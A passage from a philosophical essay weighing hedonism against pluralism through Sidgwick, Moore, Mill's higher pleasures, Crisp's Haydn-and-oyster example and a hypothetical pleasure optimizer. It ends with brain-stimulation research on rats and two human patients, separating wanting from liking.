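The evidence is thinnest for knowledge, because researchers usually measure education instead and compare it with people's overall reports of happiness or satisfaction rather than their feelings from moment to moment. Jiang (2022), in *Influence of college education on happiness*, used China's rapid expansion of university places from 1999, which gave some people a much better chance of going to college than others of nearly the same age. This makes it easier to separate the effect of college from the effect of being the sort of person who goes. Jiang found that college increased reported happiness, more for men than for women. It seemed to do so by improving people's health, their political standing, and their own and their families' social status, not by raising their incomes.

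If Jiang is right, this finding only weakly supports the idea that knowledge brings pleasure, because a graduate who had forgotten everything he learned would still have the status. The finding also isn't secure, because although most earlier studies found a positive link between higher education and happiness, *Why does higher education sometimes lead to unhappiness in China?* describes the link as still controversial.

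*An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* found that education is related differently to happiness and to life satisfaction. The researchers suggest that educated people may be more satisfied because they have achieved what they worked for, which needn't make them feel any better day to day. However, they measured well-being at age 26, and earlier research suggests that more and less educated people don't differ in happiness until about 35.

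There is some more direct evidence that learning is pleasant. A set of slides on the Mappiness data from the UK Data Service lists visits to exhibitions, museums and libraries among the happiest activities, along with socialising, hobbies and singing. But people mostly go to museums when they feel like it, and such visits account for only a small part of what anyone knows. The World Happiness Report doesn't provide independent evidence, because its measure of positive emotion already includes learning or doing something interesting.

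### How good is the fit?

A correlation of 0.39 is respectable in psychology, but it allows many exceptions. If autonomy and positive affect both follow a bell curve and have correlation r, then for two people picked at random, the chance that the one with more autonomy also has more positive affect is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. For r = 0.39 this is about 63%. In the other 37% of pairs, the person who feels better has less autonomy. Measurement error probably makes the connection look weaker than it is, but it would have to be far stronger to resemble the first three rows of the widower's table, where more pleasure always came with more friendship.

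A hedonist and a pluralist can still give the same advice to someone they know nothing about, because they only need to know what is likely to help. They may disagree once they know the person better. Suppose the widower tries the choir for a year, likes the people well enough, and finds that he enjoys his evenings more at home with the radio. If nobody else's pleasure is at stake and nothing is likely to change, the hedonist should tell him to stay at home. A pluralist may think he should keep going to the choir. This disagreement can arise without an implant, but it is mild because little pleasure or friendship is at stake.

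The agreement may also be less close than the figures suggest. Nearly all these studies ask people whether they feel supported, connected or free. If the other singers only pretended to like the widower, he would still tell the interviewer that he had friends he could count on. So the studies mainly show how pleasure correlates with believing that one has friends, whereas a pluralist cares about actually having them.

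The research on autonomy and relatedness is also somewhat circular. Psychologists who call these basic needs use a set of conditions to decide what counts as one. According to *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, one condition is that satisfying the need should lead directly to more positive feelings. It is therefore unsurprising that the needs they recognize go with positive feelings, since a candidate that didn't would probably have been excluded.

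However, the studies leave out much of what Sidgwick was talking about. He meant all the pleasure that a thing eventually produces, for everybody. Moore complained that Sidgwick hadn't sufficiently separated the pleasantness of a state from its tendency to produce pleasure later, and experience sampling measures only the pleasantness. A nurse may be miserable on a night shift that spares her patients a great deal of pain. Sidgwick could explain why people praise her work, and why they think well of paid work in general although they don't enjoy it. To refute him, one would need to find something that people praise highly but that does little for anyone's happiness in the long run, and long-run effects are much harder to measure than how someone feels at the moment.

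The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Sidgwick's. Company and a sense of freedom usually go with feeling somewhat better, and company probably causes some of the improvement, but no one knows whether people praise things in proportion to the total pleasure they bring. That is a problem for anyone who argues for hedonism from a close match between praise and pleasure. It isn't an objection to hedonism itself, according to which friendship is worth as much as the pleasure it brings, however much or little that is.

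### Moore's reply to Sidgwick

Moore thought the argument would fail even if the fit were perfect. In section 54 of *Principia Ethica*, he grants for the sake of argument that common sense praises things in proportion to the pleasure they produce, and that common sense is generally right. This would show that pleasure is a good criterion of right action, because whatever produced the most pleasure would also produce the most good. It wouldn't show that pleasure is the only good, because the greatest quantity of pleasure might simply be, in Moore's words, "under actual conditions, generally accompanied by the greatest quantity of other goods".

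A criterion is something we can use to tell whether something else is present. A doctor can use a patient's temperature to judge how serious an infection is, but a high temperature isn't the infection, and a drug that lowers the temperature may not treat the infection. If Moore is right, someone who wanted to do the most good could safely use pleasure as a guide while actual conditions lasted, but would have no guarantee that it would remain reliable if those conditions changed.

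Sidgwick might answer that it would be odd for several independent goods to rise and fall with pleasure, whereas if pleasure is the only good, there is nothing to explain. Moore admits that the coincidence might seem strange, but says its strangeness doesn't show that it is an illusion, since it may have some other explanation. He adds that if we had a direct intuition that pleasure was not the only good, we would have to accept the coincidence even without an explanation.

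That last step relies heavily on intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore used "intuition" to mean only a judgment that we don't infer from anything else, and he didn't think intuitions were infallible. Since they can be wrong, an unexplained coincidence should count somewhat against them. But a looser fit is less of a coincidence, and on the evidence about friendship and freedom, there isn't much to explain.

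Moore also doubted Sidgwick's own examples showed that people call a thing better the more pleasure it yields. He replied that cases like useless freedom and fanatical virtue show at most that people don't call a thing good unless it yields more pleasure than pain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old friend who has seen the widower through his wife's illness brings him 3 units of pleasure on balance, and an amusing new acquaintance brings him 6. Both friendships pass Sidgwick's test because both yield more pleasure than pain. People could value the old friendship far more highly, and this would be consistent with all of Sidgwick's examples. To show that people value things in proportion to the pleasure they produce, he would have had to compare things that all produce pleasure on balance and show that people rank them by how much they produce.

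Moore is slightly unfair to Sidgwick on the example of knowledge, because Sidgwick does make a claim about degrees there. He says that the honour people pay to science follows "a tolerably exact utilitarian scale", with more for the sciences that have proved fruitful. But he offers little evidence for this beyond people's complaints about apparently useless research, which concern only the bottom of the scale. He doesn't show, for example, that people honour medicine more than astronomy, or that the difference in honour matches the difference in the pleasure the two sciences produce.

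### Do these goods please us because we value them?

Moore suggested that the coincidence might have other explanations but didn't supply one in that section. People's tendency to enjoy what they praise has at least two plausible explanations. On a pleasure-first account, people praise friendship because friends make them happy. On a value-first account, friends make people happy largely because people already think friendship matters.

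Mill's story about how people come to love money is a pleasure-first account. In an evolutionary version, ancestors who enjoyed company, having control over their lives and finding things out may have survived more often and had more children. *Clarifying Eudaimonia* similarly describes psychological needs as having drawn people towards situations in which our species thrived. Praise would have come later, when people began to recommend to one another what they already enjoyed.

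The value-first account fits other cases better. A mathematician is delighted when a proof works because she thinks the theorem is worth proving. If she decided the theorem was trivial, she would lose most of her delight. The widower is pleased by the tenor's recovery only because he already cares about the tenor. On an evolutionary version of this account, natural selection favoured the caring itself. People would have learned not to rely on a man who stood by his friends only while he was enjoying himself. Those who cared about their friends in bad times as well may have done better. Pleasure would then be a kind of signal that something they cared about was going well.

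The value-first account weakens Sidgwick's argument. If people enjoy things because they think them good, then praise and pleasure will go together whatever is really good, and hedonists can't cite this as support for their view. But the account, especially its evolutionary version, doesn't show that pluralism is true. Natural selection favours attitudes that help people to leave descendants, whether or not those attitudes are correct, so it could explain why people think friendship is good in itself even if it isn't.

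The pleasure-first account is more helpful to hedonists, because it explains why people praise friendship without supposing that friendship has value of its own. But it doesn't show that friendship has none. Someone might take up history because the stories are fun, and only later decide that understanding the past is valuable in itself. She could be right, even though pleasure first drew her to the subject.

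The fit may be only weak evidence for hedonism, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives hedonism and pluralism a probability of 50% each. She thinks a close fit would be 90% likely if hedonism were true and 80% likely if pluralism were true, since people might well enjoy what they value. If she then learns that the fit is close, her probability for hedonism should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. To move her much further, a hedonist would have to persuade her that a close fit would be unlikely if pluralism were true.

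### What could separate the two explanations?

Researchers could ask new members of a choir every week how much they enjoy one another's company and how much they think their friendships matter apart from the enjoyment. If enjoyment usually rose first, this would favour the pleasure-first account. If people first came to care about one another and then enjoyed the rehearsals more, it would favour the value-first account. Both might happen, as with Sidgwick's player who comes to care about winning.

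Another useful kind of evidence would be how people react when they find out that they were mistaken. Suppose a woman learns that a friend who died years ago had only ever pretended to like her. She loses no future company by learning this, but most people would expect her to be upset and to take less pleasure in her memories. Her pleasure apparently depended on believing that the friendship was real. Defenders of the pleasure-first account can reply that she had learned to associate real friends with good times and false ones with trouble, so the case doesn't refute them. If people who had never suffered from a false friend were just as upset, that would be harder for them to explain.

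Some people with depression lose much of their capacity to feel pleasure, a condition called anhedonia. If they had no hope of enjoying their friendships again but still thought them worth having, even setting aside any good to their friends, then present or expected pleasure couldn't be sustaining that judgment. But the judgment could still be a habit formed when they did enjoy their friendships, much as Mill thought a virtuous person might go on doing right without any thought of pleasure. And babies enjoy company long before they can judge that anything is good, so the value-first account can't fully explain why people enjoy company.

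The pleasure-first account may well be right about the comfort of having people around, and the value-first account about the pleasure of proving a theorem or seeing a friend recover. Even a complete history of how people came to value these things would not settle whether they are right to value them. Sidgwick's point about the origin of our desires applies equally to the origin of the praise his own argument relies on.

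## Do Mill's higher pleasures turn hedonism into pluralism?

In the table of the widower's options, the hedonist counted only how much pleasure each option would bring him, so she had to rank the implant first. Mill thought a hedonist should also consider the kind of pleasure. If the pleasures of friendship are better in kind than those of the implant, the hedonist could tell the widower to move back near his old friends, just as the pluralist does. Mill's critics reply that anyone who reasons like this has stopped being a hedonist.

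### The test of competent judges

Mill introduced higher pleasures in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, in reply to the complaint that a philosophy of pleasure is fit only for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had mostly answered that the pleasures of the mind are better than those of the body because they last longer, cost less and are safer. Mill agreed, but thought utilitarians could also say that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable in themselves. He said it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when we judge everything else by quality as well. His higher pleasures are those of the intellect, the feelings, the imagination and the moral sentiments, as opposed to those of mere sensation.

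Mill says that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. Sometimes they would choose it even though it brought more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other pleasure "which their nature is capable of". In that case its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters. If the judges disagree, we should go by the majority. Mill adds that we have no better way of comparing quantities, since only people who have felt two pains can say which is more acute.

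Mill has no doubt that hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied with their lives. He attributes this mainly to a sense of dignity. But he denies that the intelligent person gives up any happiness by refusing, because being happy is different from being content. Sturgeon suggests, as a rough approximation, that a person's contentment is the share of their capacity for happiness that they fill. Suppose Socrates could have 1,000 units of happiness and has 100, while a fool could have 50 and has 45. The fool is 90% content and Socrates only 10%, but Socrates is more than twice as happy. Mill says that if the fool would rather stay as he is, it is because he knows only his own kind of life.

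One objection is that many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. Mill answers that some of them are merely weak, like people who ruin their health by drinking although they know health matters more. Others loved poetry when they were young but lost the ability to enjoy it because their work and company gave them no chance to use it, so they no longer count as competent judges. Mill is often right about people, but these explanations make his test hard to fail, since he can disqualify almost anyone who ends up preferring the lower pleasures. To use the test fairly, we would need to check separately whether someone had lost the ability, for example by giving him a free month and some good books.

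Roger Crisp, in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), adds that a judge must have enjoyed both pleasures, and for the right reasons. Somebody who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds him of a beautiful lecturer doesn't qualify. Alan Ryan worries that a philosopher who is a half-hearted sensualist can't judge a life of debauchery any better than a sensualist can judge philosophy. Crisp replies that many of the philosophers he knows are perfectly able to enjoy physical pleasures. He thinks the judges' preferences are only evidence about which pleasure is better and don't make it better, so the judges could be wrong.

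### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at 77. The alternative is the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If only the intensity and duration of pleasure count, as Bentham thought, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's, a conclusion many people find hard to believe.

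Mill's remarks about quality suggest two ways to avoid it. Let H be the amount of higher pleasure in a life and L the amount of lower pleasure, where an amount is intensity multiplied by duration.

- On the always-wins reading, life A is better than life B if A has more H. Only if they have equal H does the life with more L win.
- On the multiplier reading, the value of a life is qH + L, where q is a number greater than 1. Bentham's view is the same formula with q = 1.

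Suppose, with invented numbers, that Haydn has 100 units of higher pleasure a year for 77 years, or 7,700 in all, and that the oyster has 1 unit of lower pleasure a year. This ignores Haydn's lower pleasures.

| View | Haydn's life | Oyster's life after t years | When the oyster's life becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham (q = 1) | 7,700 | t | after 7,700 years |
| Multiplier, with q = 1,000 | 7,700,000 | t | after 7.7 million years |
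| Higher always wins | H = 7,700 | H = 0, L = t | never |

A larger q only increases how long the oyster must live before its life is better than Haydn's. Crisp points out that someone could think Haydn's life many thousands of times as good as the oyster's and still have to choose the oyster's if it were long enough. So anyone who thinks no oyster's life could ever be better than Haydn's needs something closer to the always-wins reading.

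But that reading has strange results in ordinary life. Crisp compares reading all of Jane Austen with skipping *Northanger Abbey* in exchange for plenty of lower pleasures of many kinds. He thinks the second choice perfectly reasonable, but on the always-wins reading it would be a mistake. People would also have to stick to philosophy for as long as they could enjoy it properly, and have a gin and tonic only when too tired to go on. Crisp suspects that Mill did believe something like this, and thinks it too extreme. *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* discusses a similar objection by Michael Hauskeller and Kristin Schaupp, who say that most people wouldn't renounce chocolate or sex even for greater amounts of reading or opera. The article replies that Mill need not have been trying to show that they would.

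On an intermediate position, a large enough amount of higher pleasure is better than any amount of lower pleasure, but a small amount need not be. One formula with this result is H + 100L/(L + 100), where H and L are the amounts of higher and lower pleasure. Lower pleasures can never add more than 100 to the value of a life, so the oyster's life never becomes as valuable as Haydn's. If all of Austen is worth 60 and *Northanger Abbey* accounts for 10 of that, a reader who gives up *Northanger Abbey* for 100 units of lower pleasure goes from 60 to 100. However, the formula makes the oyster's ten-thousandth year worth about a ten-thousandth as much as its first. A hedonist would have to explain why, and cannot say that the oyster enjoys the later year less, because Crisp stipulates that it enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first.

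Crisp notices a further puzzle for any view on which quantity can't make up for quality. If we line up experiences from the most bodily to the most intellectual, there must be a point where no amount of one experience can equal the next. It is hard to see why such a small step should make such an enormous difference in value.

Mill's text doesn't settle which reading is right. Davies notes in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures* that the crucial sentence can be read in two ways, one of which is that people wouldn't trade even the tiniest amount of a higher pleasure. Sturgeon doubts that Mill meant anything so strong. The exchanges Mill says people would refuse are momentous, such as an educated person becoming an ignoramus. And human nature may be capable of only a finite quantity of lower pleasure, so Mill leaves open whether a quantity beyond human reach would be enough. If Sturgeon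 is right, the text is compatible with the multiplier reading, and Mill may have no answer to the angel.

### The dilemma

Both readings assume that a hedonist is entitled to talk about the quality of pleasures, which Sidgwick denied in the *Methods of Ethics*. He allowed that hedonists can call some pleasures inferior because pain accompanies or follows them. He also warned against confusing a strong pleasure with a strong sensation, since a subtle feeling can be more pleasant than an absorbing one. But both points are compatible with measuring pleasure by quantity alone.

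Sidgwick then argued that we call all pleasures by that name because they are pleasant, so we can compare how pleasant they are. Someone who wants only pleasure must always prefer the more pleasant one. When people say that the pleasures of affection are better than those of appetite, they often mean that affection is more pleasant, which is a difference in quantity. If they mean that affection is nobler although less pleasant, they have introduced what Sidgwick calls "a non-hedonistic ground of preference". So if higher quality is just more pleasure, Mill has added nothing to Bentham, and if it is something else, Mill has given up hedonism.

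Other critics pressed the same dilemma. F. H. Bradley, whom Fletcher (2008) quotes in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, wrote that if we go outside pleasure to explain what "higher" means, "we have thrown over Hedonism altogether". Moore compared pleasure to colour. If colour were the only good thing, nobody could have a reason to prefer red to blue, unless red were more of a colour. In section 56 of *Principia Ethica*, Moore agreed with Mill and common sense that some less pleasant states are better than more pleasant ones, but he took this as a reason to reject hedonism.

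T. H. Green, an Oxford contemporary of Bradley's, focused on Mill's remark about dignity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Green argued that people whose sense of dignity makes them refuse to become fools must already think a life of using one's mind is valuable. On Green's view, as in the value-first account, Mill's judges enjoy such a life because they think it valuable, so its value can't come from their enjoyment.

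Mill could partly answer this by saying that people with a strong sense of dignity would be miserable if they sank to a lower kind of life, since he describes that sense as an essential part of their happiness. But a person who became a fool would presumably lose his sense of dignity too, and so wouldn't be miserable. If he still has a reason to refuse to become one, it must be either that he would lose a great deal of pleasure or that he values something other than pleasure. Mill has to say it is the loss of pleasure, which returns him to Sidgwick's question of how quality differs from quantity.

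### Can quality count if only pleasure is good?

Fletcher thinks that Bradley and Moore drew their conclusion too quickly. In his example, one person gets pleasure from reading Plato and another from skimming stones, each with an intensity of 10 and a duration of 20. Fletcher gives no figures for quality, but suppose it is 3 for Plato and 1 for skimming stones, and that a pleasure's value is its intensity times its duration times its quality. Then the first pleasure is worth 600 and the second 200. If neither person enjoys the activity, the intensity is zero and so is the value, however fine the activity. A pluralist who thinks that understanding Plato is good in itself would still assign some value to a bored reader's understanding. A hedonist who counts quality would assign it none, and can therefore maintain that only pleasures are good.

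That shows that Mill's position isn't contradictory. But some pluralists would also say that the bored reader gains nothing. On the hybrid view of well-being, knowledge and friendship benefit only people who enjoy or want them. A pluralist who requires enjoyment could use the same formula, with the quality number standing for how good the activity is. She and Mill would then agree about the value of every possible life and disagree only about whether that value belongs to the pleasure alone or to the pleasure and the activity together. That philosophical disagreement is real, but it wouldn't affect anyone's decision about what kinds of lives to create.

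Fletcher himself doubts that there is any reason to believe pleasures differ in quality. A longer or more intense pleasure is better because there is more of it, but it is hard to see why the pleasure of poetry should be better than an equal pleasure from skittles. Fletcher doesn't find that higher pleasures feel superior. He also agrees with the philosopher Fred Feldman that giving the answer most people want about Plato isn't enough to justify the appeal to quality.

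Crisp defends Mill by saying that explanations have to stop somewhere. Bentham can't explain why intensity and duration make a pleasure more valuable, so Mill needn't explain why nobility does. Nor does nobility have to be good by itself. Lasting for four minutes isn't good by itself either, yet it makes a pleasure better than one that lasts for two. Crisp isn't fully satisfied with this defence, and he ends up rejecting hedonism. If nobility can make an enjoyment more valuable, he asks, why couldn't a noble experience that nobody enjoyed have some value too? The comparison with duration shows that nobility could add value only to experiences that someone enjoys. But Mill lacks a reason to think that nobility resembles duration, given that a longer pleasure contains more pleasure and a nobler one apparently needn't.

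Jonathan Riley, in *Is Qualitative Hedonism Incoherent?* (1999), also argues that Mill's view is coherent. He was answering Geoffrey Scarre, who had objected that Riley's version contained non-hedonistic elements even if it was formally compatible with there being only one kind of value. Riley denies that it relies on any non-hedonistic standard. A defender of Mill is right to try to show this, because formal consistency is easy to achieve. But Riley can succeed only if the competent judges are comparing pleasures as pleasures. If some of them choose poetry because they think understanding is worth having apart from the pleasure it gives, their preference isn't evidence about pleasure.

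### Two ways of being more pleasant

Sturgeon instead accepts that higher pleasures are more pleasant. He notices that Mill uses "quantity" and "intensity" interchangeably, and concludes that by "quantity" Mill meant only intensity, not duration. On this interpretation, quality is a second feature that makes a pleasure more pleasant. For instance, two songs might please someone equally intensely, but one might still be the greater pleasure because of its quality. The judges who choose the higher pleasure give up some intensity but get more pleasure overall.

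This explains a passage that puzzled many readers, in which Mill insists that people who choose higher pleasures aren't sacrificing happiness. As he defines happiness, they would be sacrificing it if higher pleasures were better but less pleasant. He also describes the judges as deciding which way of life is "most grateful to the feelings", which sounds like a question about pleasantness. Sturgeon thinks Mill held this strict hedonism rather than a weaker kind, on which only pleasures are good but their value can depend on more than how pleasant they are. Fletcher's formula allows for the weaker kind.

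This reply preserves Mill's hedonism better than the others do, and it fits what he wrote. But it turns the superiority of the higher pleasures into a claim about how pleasant they are, which could be false. Mill's evidence is that experienced people prefer them, which is good evidence only if people always prefer what they find more pleasant, as Mill believed they do. Sidgwick's man who would rather know a painful truth is a counterexample, and judges like him might choose philosophy even though they found it less pleasant. Sturgeon finds hedonism implausible and defends Mill only against the charge of inconsistency.

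Moore's argument relies on his assumption that pleasure is a single special feeling, the same in every pleasant experience. In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, Feldman replies that "there simply is no such feeling". If he is right, the colour comparison has no common ingredient to refer to, and Moore can't infer that pleasures differ in value only by containing more or less of it. This doesn't quite defeat Sidgwick, who had also failed to find a single quality in all his enjoyments, and who needs only the claim that some are more pleasant than others.

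Feldman later let the value of a pleasure depend on more than its intensity and duration. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life* explains that this value can be adjusted, for instance according to whether it is appropriate to be pleased by the pleasure's object. Feldman answers Moore that everything with basic value in such a theory is still a pleasure or a pain. This is consistent for the same reason that Fletcher's formula is. But a theory that adjusts pleasures for the worth of their objects needs a separate account of which objects are worth enjoying, and a pluralist could supply it.

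### Mill as a perfectionist

Perhaps Mill wasn't a hedonist to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "a pleasure" can mean either a pleasant state of mind or an activity someone enjoys, as when a person calls surfing her greatest pleasure. Mill counts music and health among pleasures, and says that his judges prefer a "manner of existence" that uses their higher faculties. If the higher pleasures are activities that are better in themselves than other activities, then Mill has abandoned the claim that only a state of mind can be good in itself.

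The entry favours Brink's interpretation, which it calls perfectionist, that happiness for Mill consists in using one's human capacities well. *On Liberty* gives this interpretation some support. Mill says there that he appeals to the interests of man "as a progressive being", and that people who let others choose their plan of life need only an ape's ability to imitate. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, reaches a similar interpretation from Mill's *Autobiography* by considering how Mill's development had failed.

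Brink's interpretation explains the remarks about dignity and Socrates well. Its main difficulty is that a few paragraphs earlier Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. The encyclopedia admits that this definition is misleading on Brink's interpretation. A hedonist can also accommodate much of *On Liberty* by saying, with Skorupski, that people should develop their abilities because doing so opens up better pleasures.

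Even if Brink is right, Mill was not necessarily a pluralist, because perfectionism, as the encyclopedia defines it, holds that using one's higher capacities is the only thing good in itself. A perfectionist of this kind would care about friendship and knowledge only so far as people use their higher capacities in having them. In practice, the perfectionist would be much closer to the pluralist than Bentham was, because people can't use their capacities by having a pleasant feeling.

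### The feeling of discovery and real discovery

Suppose the choir is rehearsing a Haydn mass, and the widower suddenly hears how the voices in a fugue fit together. His delight is surely one of Mill's higher pleasures. Now suppose an improved implant could give him the same thrill of understanding while he sat at home looking at a wall. Whether that pleasure would be equally high depends on what made the original one high.

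If what made the pleasure higher was how the experience felt, the implant's pleasure is just as good. The widower would have discovered nothing, but he would feel exactly as if he had. A hedonist can consistently accept this, and Sturgeon's Mill should too if pleasantness is a matter of how an experience feels. But then quality gives no reason to prefer the rehearsal to the implant. Mill's distinction would count against giving the widower a low, dull pleasure like the oyster's, but not against giving him a good imitation of a higher one.

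If the pleasure was higher because he had really understood something, the implant's pleasure is worth less. Most people would hope to get this answer from Mill, but it makes the value of an experience depend on something outside it. Crisp compares two invented characters. Ahmed spends his life on study and good works, with some lower pleasures in between. Bina is in a coma, but her memory and imagination give her roughly the same experiences as Ahmed. Their lives are about equally good if it doesn't matter where experiences come from, but Bina's is worthless if only genuine experiences count. Crisp thinks Mill could be read either way.

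To count only genuine experiences and remain a strict hedonist, Mill would have to say that Ahmed's experiences are more pleasant than Bina's because they are genuine. Crisp suggests that Mill could refuse to accept Bina as a competent judge of her own enjoyment, since she doesn't know that she is dreaming. But then how pleasant her experience is would depend on a fact that makes no difference to how it feels to her, which is close to a contradiction on the felt-quality account of pleasure. On an attitudinal account, Mill could perhaps say that she likes the idea of helping a friend and isn't getting what she likes. Even so, he would be discounting her pleasure because she isn't really helping, and it is hard to see why he shouldn't admit that real help matters. Crisp thinks that he should, but adds that Bina's life is still better than lying in a coma and experiencing nothing, so her pleasure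 has some value even though it isn't genuine.

A third possibility is that the pleasure was higher because the widower was really using his mind. A machine could then supply the fugue but couldn't do the listening for him. If Bina worked out a sound proof in a dream, her thinking would be as real as Ahmed's, even though the room around her wasn't. This reading comes closest to Mill's own phrase about pleasures "derived from the higher faculties". It is compatible with strict hedonism only if nobody could have exactly that experience without doing the thinking. If an implant could produce the same experience without the thinking, Mill would again have to choose between valuing only the feeling and valuing something else as well.

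### What an optimizer would make of higher pleasures

If quality is only a matter of feel, a strong optimizer maximizing the value of pleasure would look for the combination of quality and quantity that yields the most value per unit of resources. Suppose that one unit of resources could produce either 1,000 units of simple bodily pleasure or 10 units of the pleasure that goes with discovery. On the multiplier reading, the optimizer should choose the second if q, the quality multiplier, is above 100. On the always-wins reading, it should choose the second however much bodily pleasure the same resources could produce, and would produce lower pleasures only where they helped to produce higher ones or used resources that could produce nothing better. On either reading, it needn't produce any discoveries, so the result would be hedonium or something like it, though perhaps with a more refined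 feeling than people usually imagine.

The optimizer would also consider pleasures that no human has ever had. Mill's test gives little help with these, because nobody has experienced both the new pleasure and the old ones. A being designed to feel only the new pleasure would be in the same position as the fool, since it would know only its own side of the question. The optimizer could build judges able to feel both, but it could also build them to prefer whichever pleasure took the fewest resources to produce. If the judges' preferences were what made a pleasure higher, the optimizer could raise the quality of any pleasure by building enough judges who preferred it. If Crisp is right that their preferences are only evidence, building such judges would make the evidence unreliable without making the pleasure any better, and we would need some other way to find out how good a new pleasure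 was.

If quality requires real thinking, the optimizer would have to make minds that think and enjoy it. These minds might spend their lives on enjoyable puzzles that the optimizer had already solved, without needing true friends or any knowledge of the outside world. A pluralist would probably prefer this to hedonium, since it contains real mental activity, but would still think that a great deal was missing.

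An optimizer following Mill would have to provide genuine discovery and friendship only if the quality of a pleasure depends on them. In that case, it would make much the same things as an optimizer for the hybrid view. Mill could still call himself a hedonist in Sturgeon's weaker sense, because he would still hold that only pleasures are good. But he would have conceded the pluralist's main point about the implant.

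On Brink's reading, Mill would have the optimizer make beings who use their higher capacities as fully as possible. If using those capacities is the only thing good in itself, the optimizer would have no reason to make these beings enjoy their lives, except where enjoyment helped them think and choose well. It might get more deliberation from beings who felt almost nothing. Hedonists would object to that future, and so would most pluralists, who count pleasure as one of the goods.

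## Can pleasure be produced without the goods that usually cause it?

Small amounts of pleasure can certainly be produced without friendship, knowledge or freedom, for example by a hot bath. Hedonists and pluralists will disagree about something important only if someone can produce a great deal of pleasure without these goods, at least as much as good company brings over many years. The most direct evidence comes from electrodes in the brain, and it is less clear than people often assume.

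### Rats at the pedal

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds gave a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain while it wandered around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that such shocks could act as a reward.

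*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that could shock their own brains by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or fewer after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding shock, rats pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and as many as 7,000 times an hour when the electrode was in one part of the midbrain.

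Well-fed rats also crossed a grid that hurt their feet to reach the pedal that stimulated their brains, and they endured more pain for it than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure for food. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. But some rats seemed to have had enough after a while. A rat with its electrode nearer the front of the brain pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal all day.

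### Two human cases

In New Orleans in 1970, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brain of a young man known as B-19, partly to try to change his sexual orientation. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 could turn on the current with a button, and he pressed it more than 1,000 times a session. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* quotes Heath's report that this gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)", and adds that he protested vigorously when the session ended. But Heath doesn't seem to have quoted B-19 saying that it felt good. The current made him want sex and more current, without satisfying either desire.

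Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells a case from 1986, in which doctors gave a middle-aged American woman an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the stimulation was erotic at nearly full power. For two years she often spent whole days pressing the button. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She probably enjoyed it, at least at first, but people can be unable to stop doing something long after they no longer enjoy it much.

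### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it. By "wanting" he means a pull toward the reward, not a considered judgment that it is worth having, and by "liking" he means the pleasure it gives. Someone may still want crisps in this sense, and keep reaching into the bag, ten minutes after he stopped enjoying them.

Researchers can't ask a rat how much it likes something, so they look at its face. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) explains that rodents, other primates and human babies share many facial reactions to pleasant and unpleasant tastes. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus in rats, where Olds had found some of his highest rates of lever pressing. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but their faces showed no extra liking for sweetness. If anything, they gaped and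 shook their heads at sugar, as rats do when something tastes bitter.

Dopamine probably explains part of this. The brain stimulation that rats work hardest for often releases dopamine, which many scientists once thought was the brain's pleasure chemical. But rats that have lost about 99% of the relevant dopamine neurons still show the normal facial expressions of liking when they taste sugar. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine levels, doesn't make ordinary people rate their pleasure higher. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge is a good guide to how much more of the drug they want but a poor guide to how much they like it. So the rats may have pressed the pedal because they craved more stimulation, not because they enjoyed it.

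The rat's pressing does not show that it felt pleasure, even if attitudinal theorists are right that wanting is what makes an experience pleasant. On the usual version of their view, a sensation is pleasant if one wants to be feeling it while one has it, whereas the pressing shows only that the rat wanted another shock.

Berridge's results don't show that Olds's rats felt nothing good, since an electrode could cause pleasure without making sugar taste any better. Facial expressions are uncertain evidence too, because rats still make the positive ones after surgeons have disconnected the whole forebrain, and such a rat quite possibly feels nothing. We also can't infer how much pleasure an animal feels from how often it presses the lever.

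Scientists can also increase liking itself by injecting certain drugs into any of several small regions of the rat brain, called hedonic hotspots. The injections make a rat show more liking for the same sugar. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes another of these regions. The injections amplify the pleasure of a taste but may not be able to create pleasure on their own. This limit hardly matters to the dispute between hedonists and pluralists, because a rat can enjoy sugar without goods such as friendship.

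### Patients who could say how they felt

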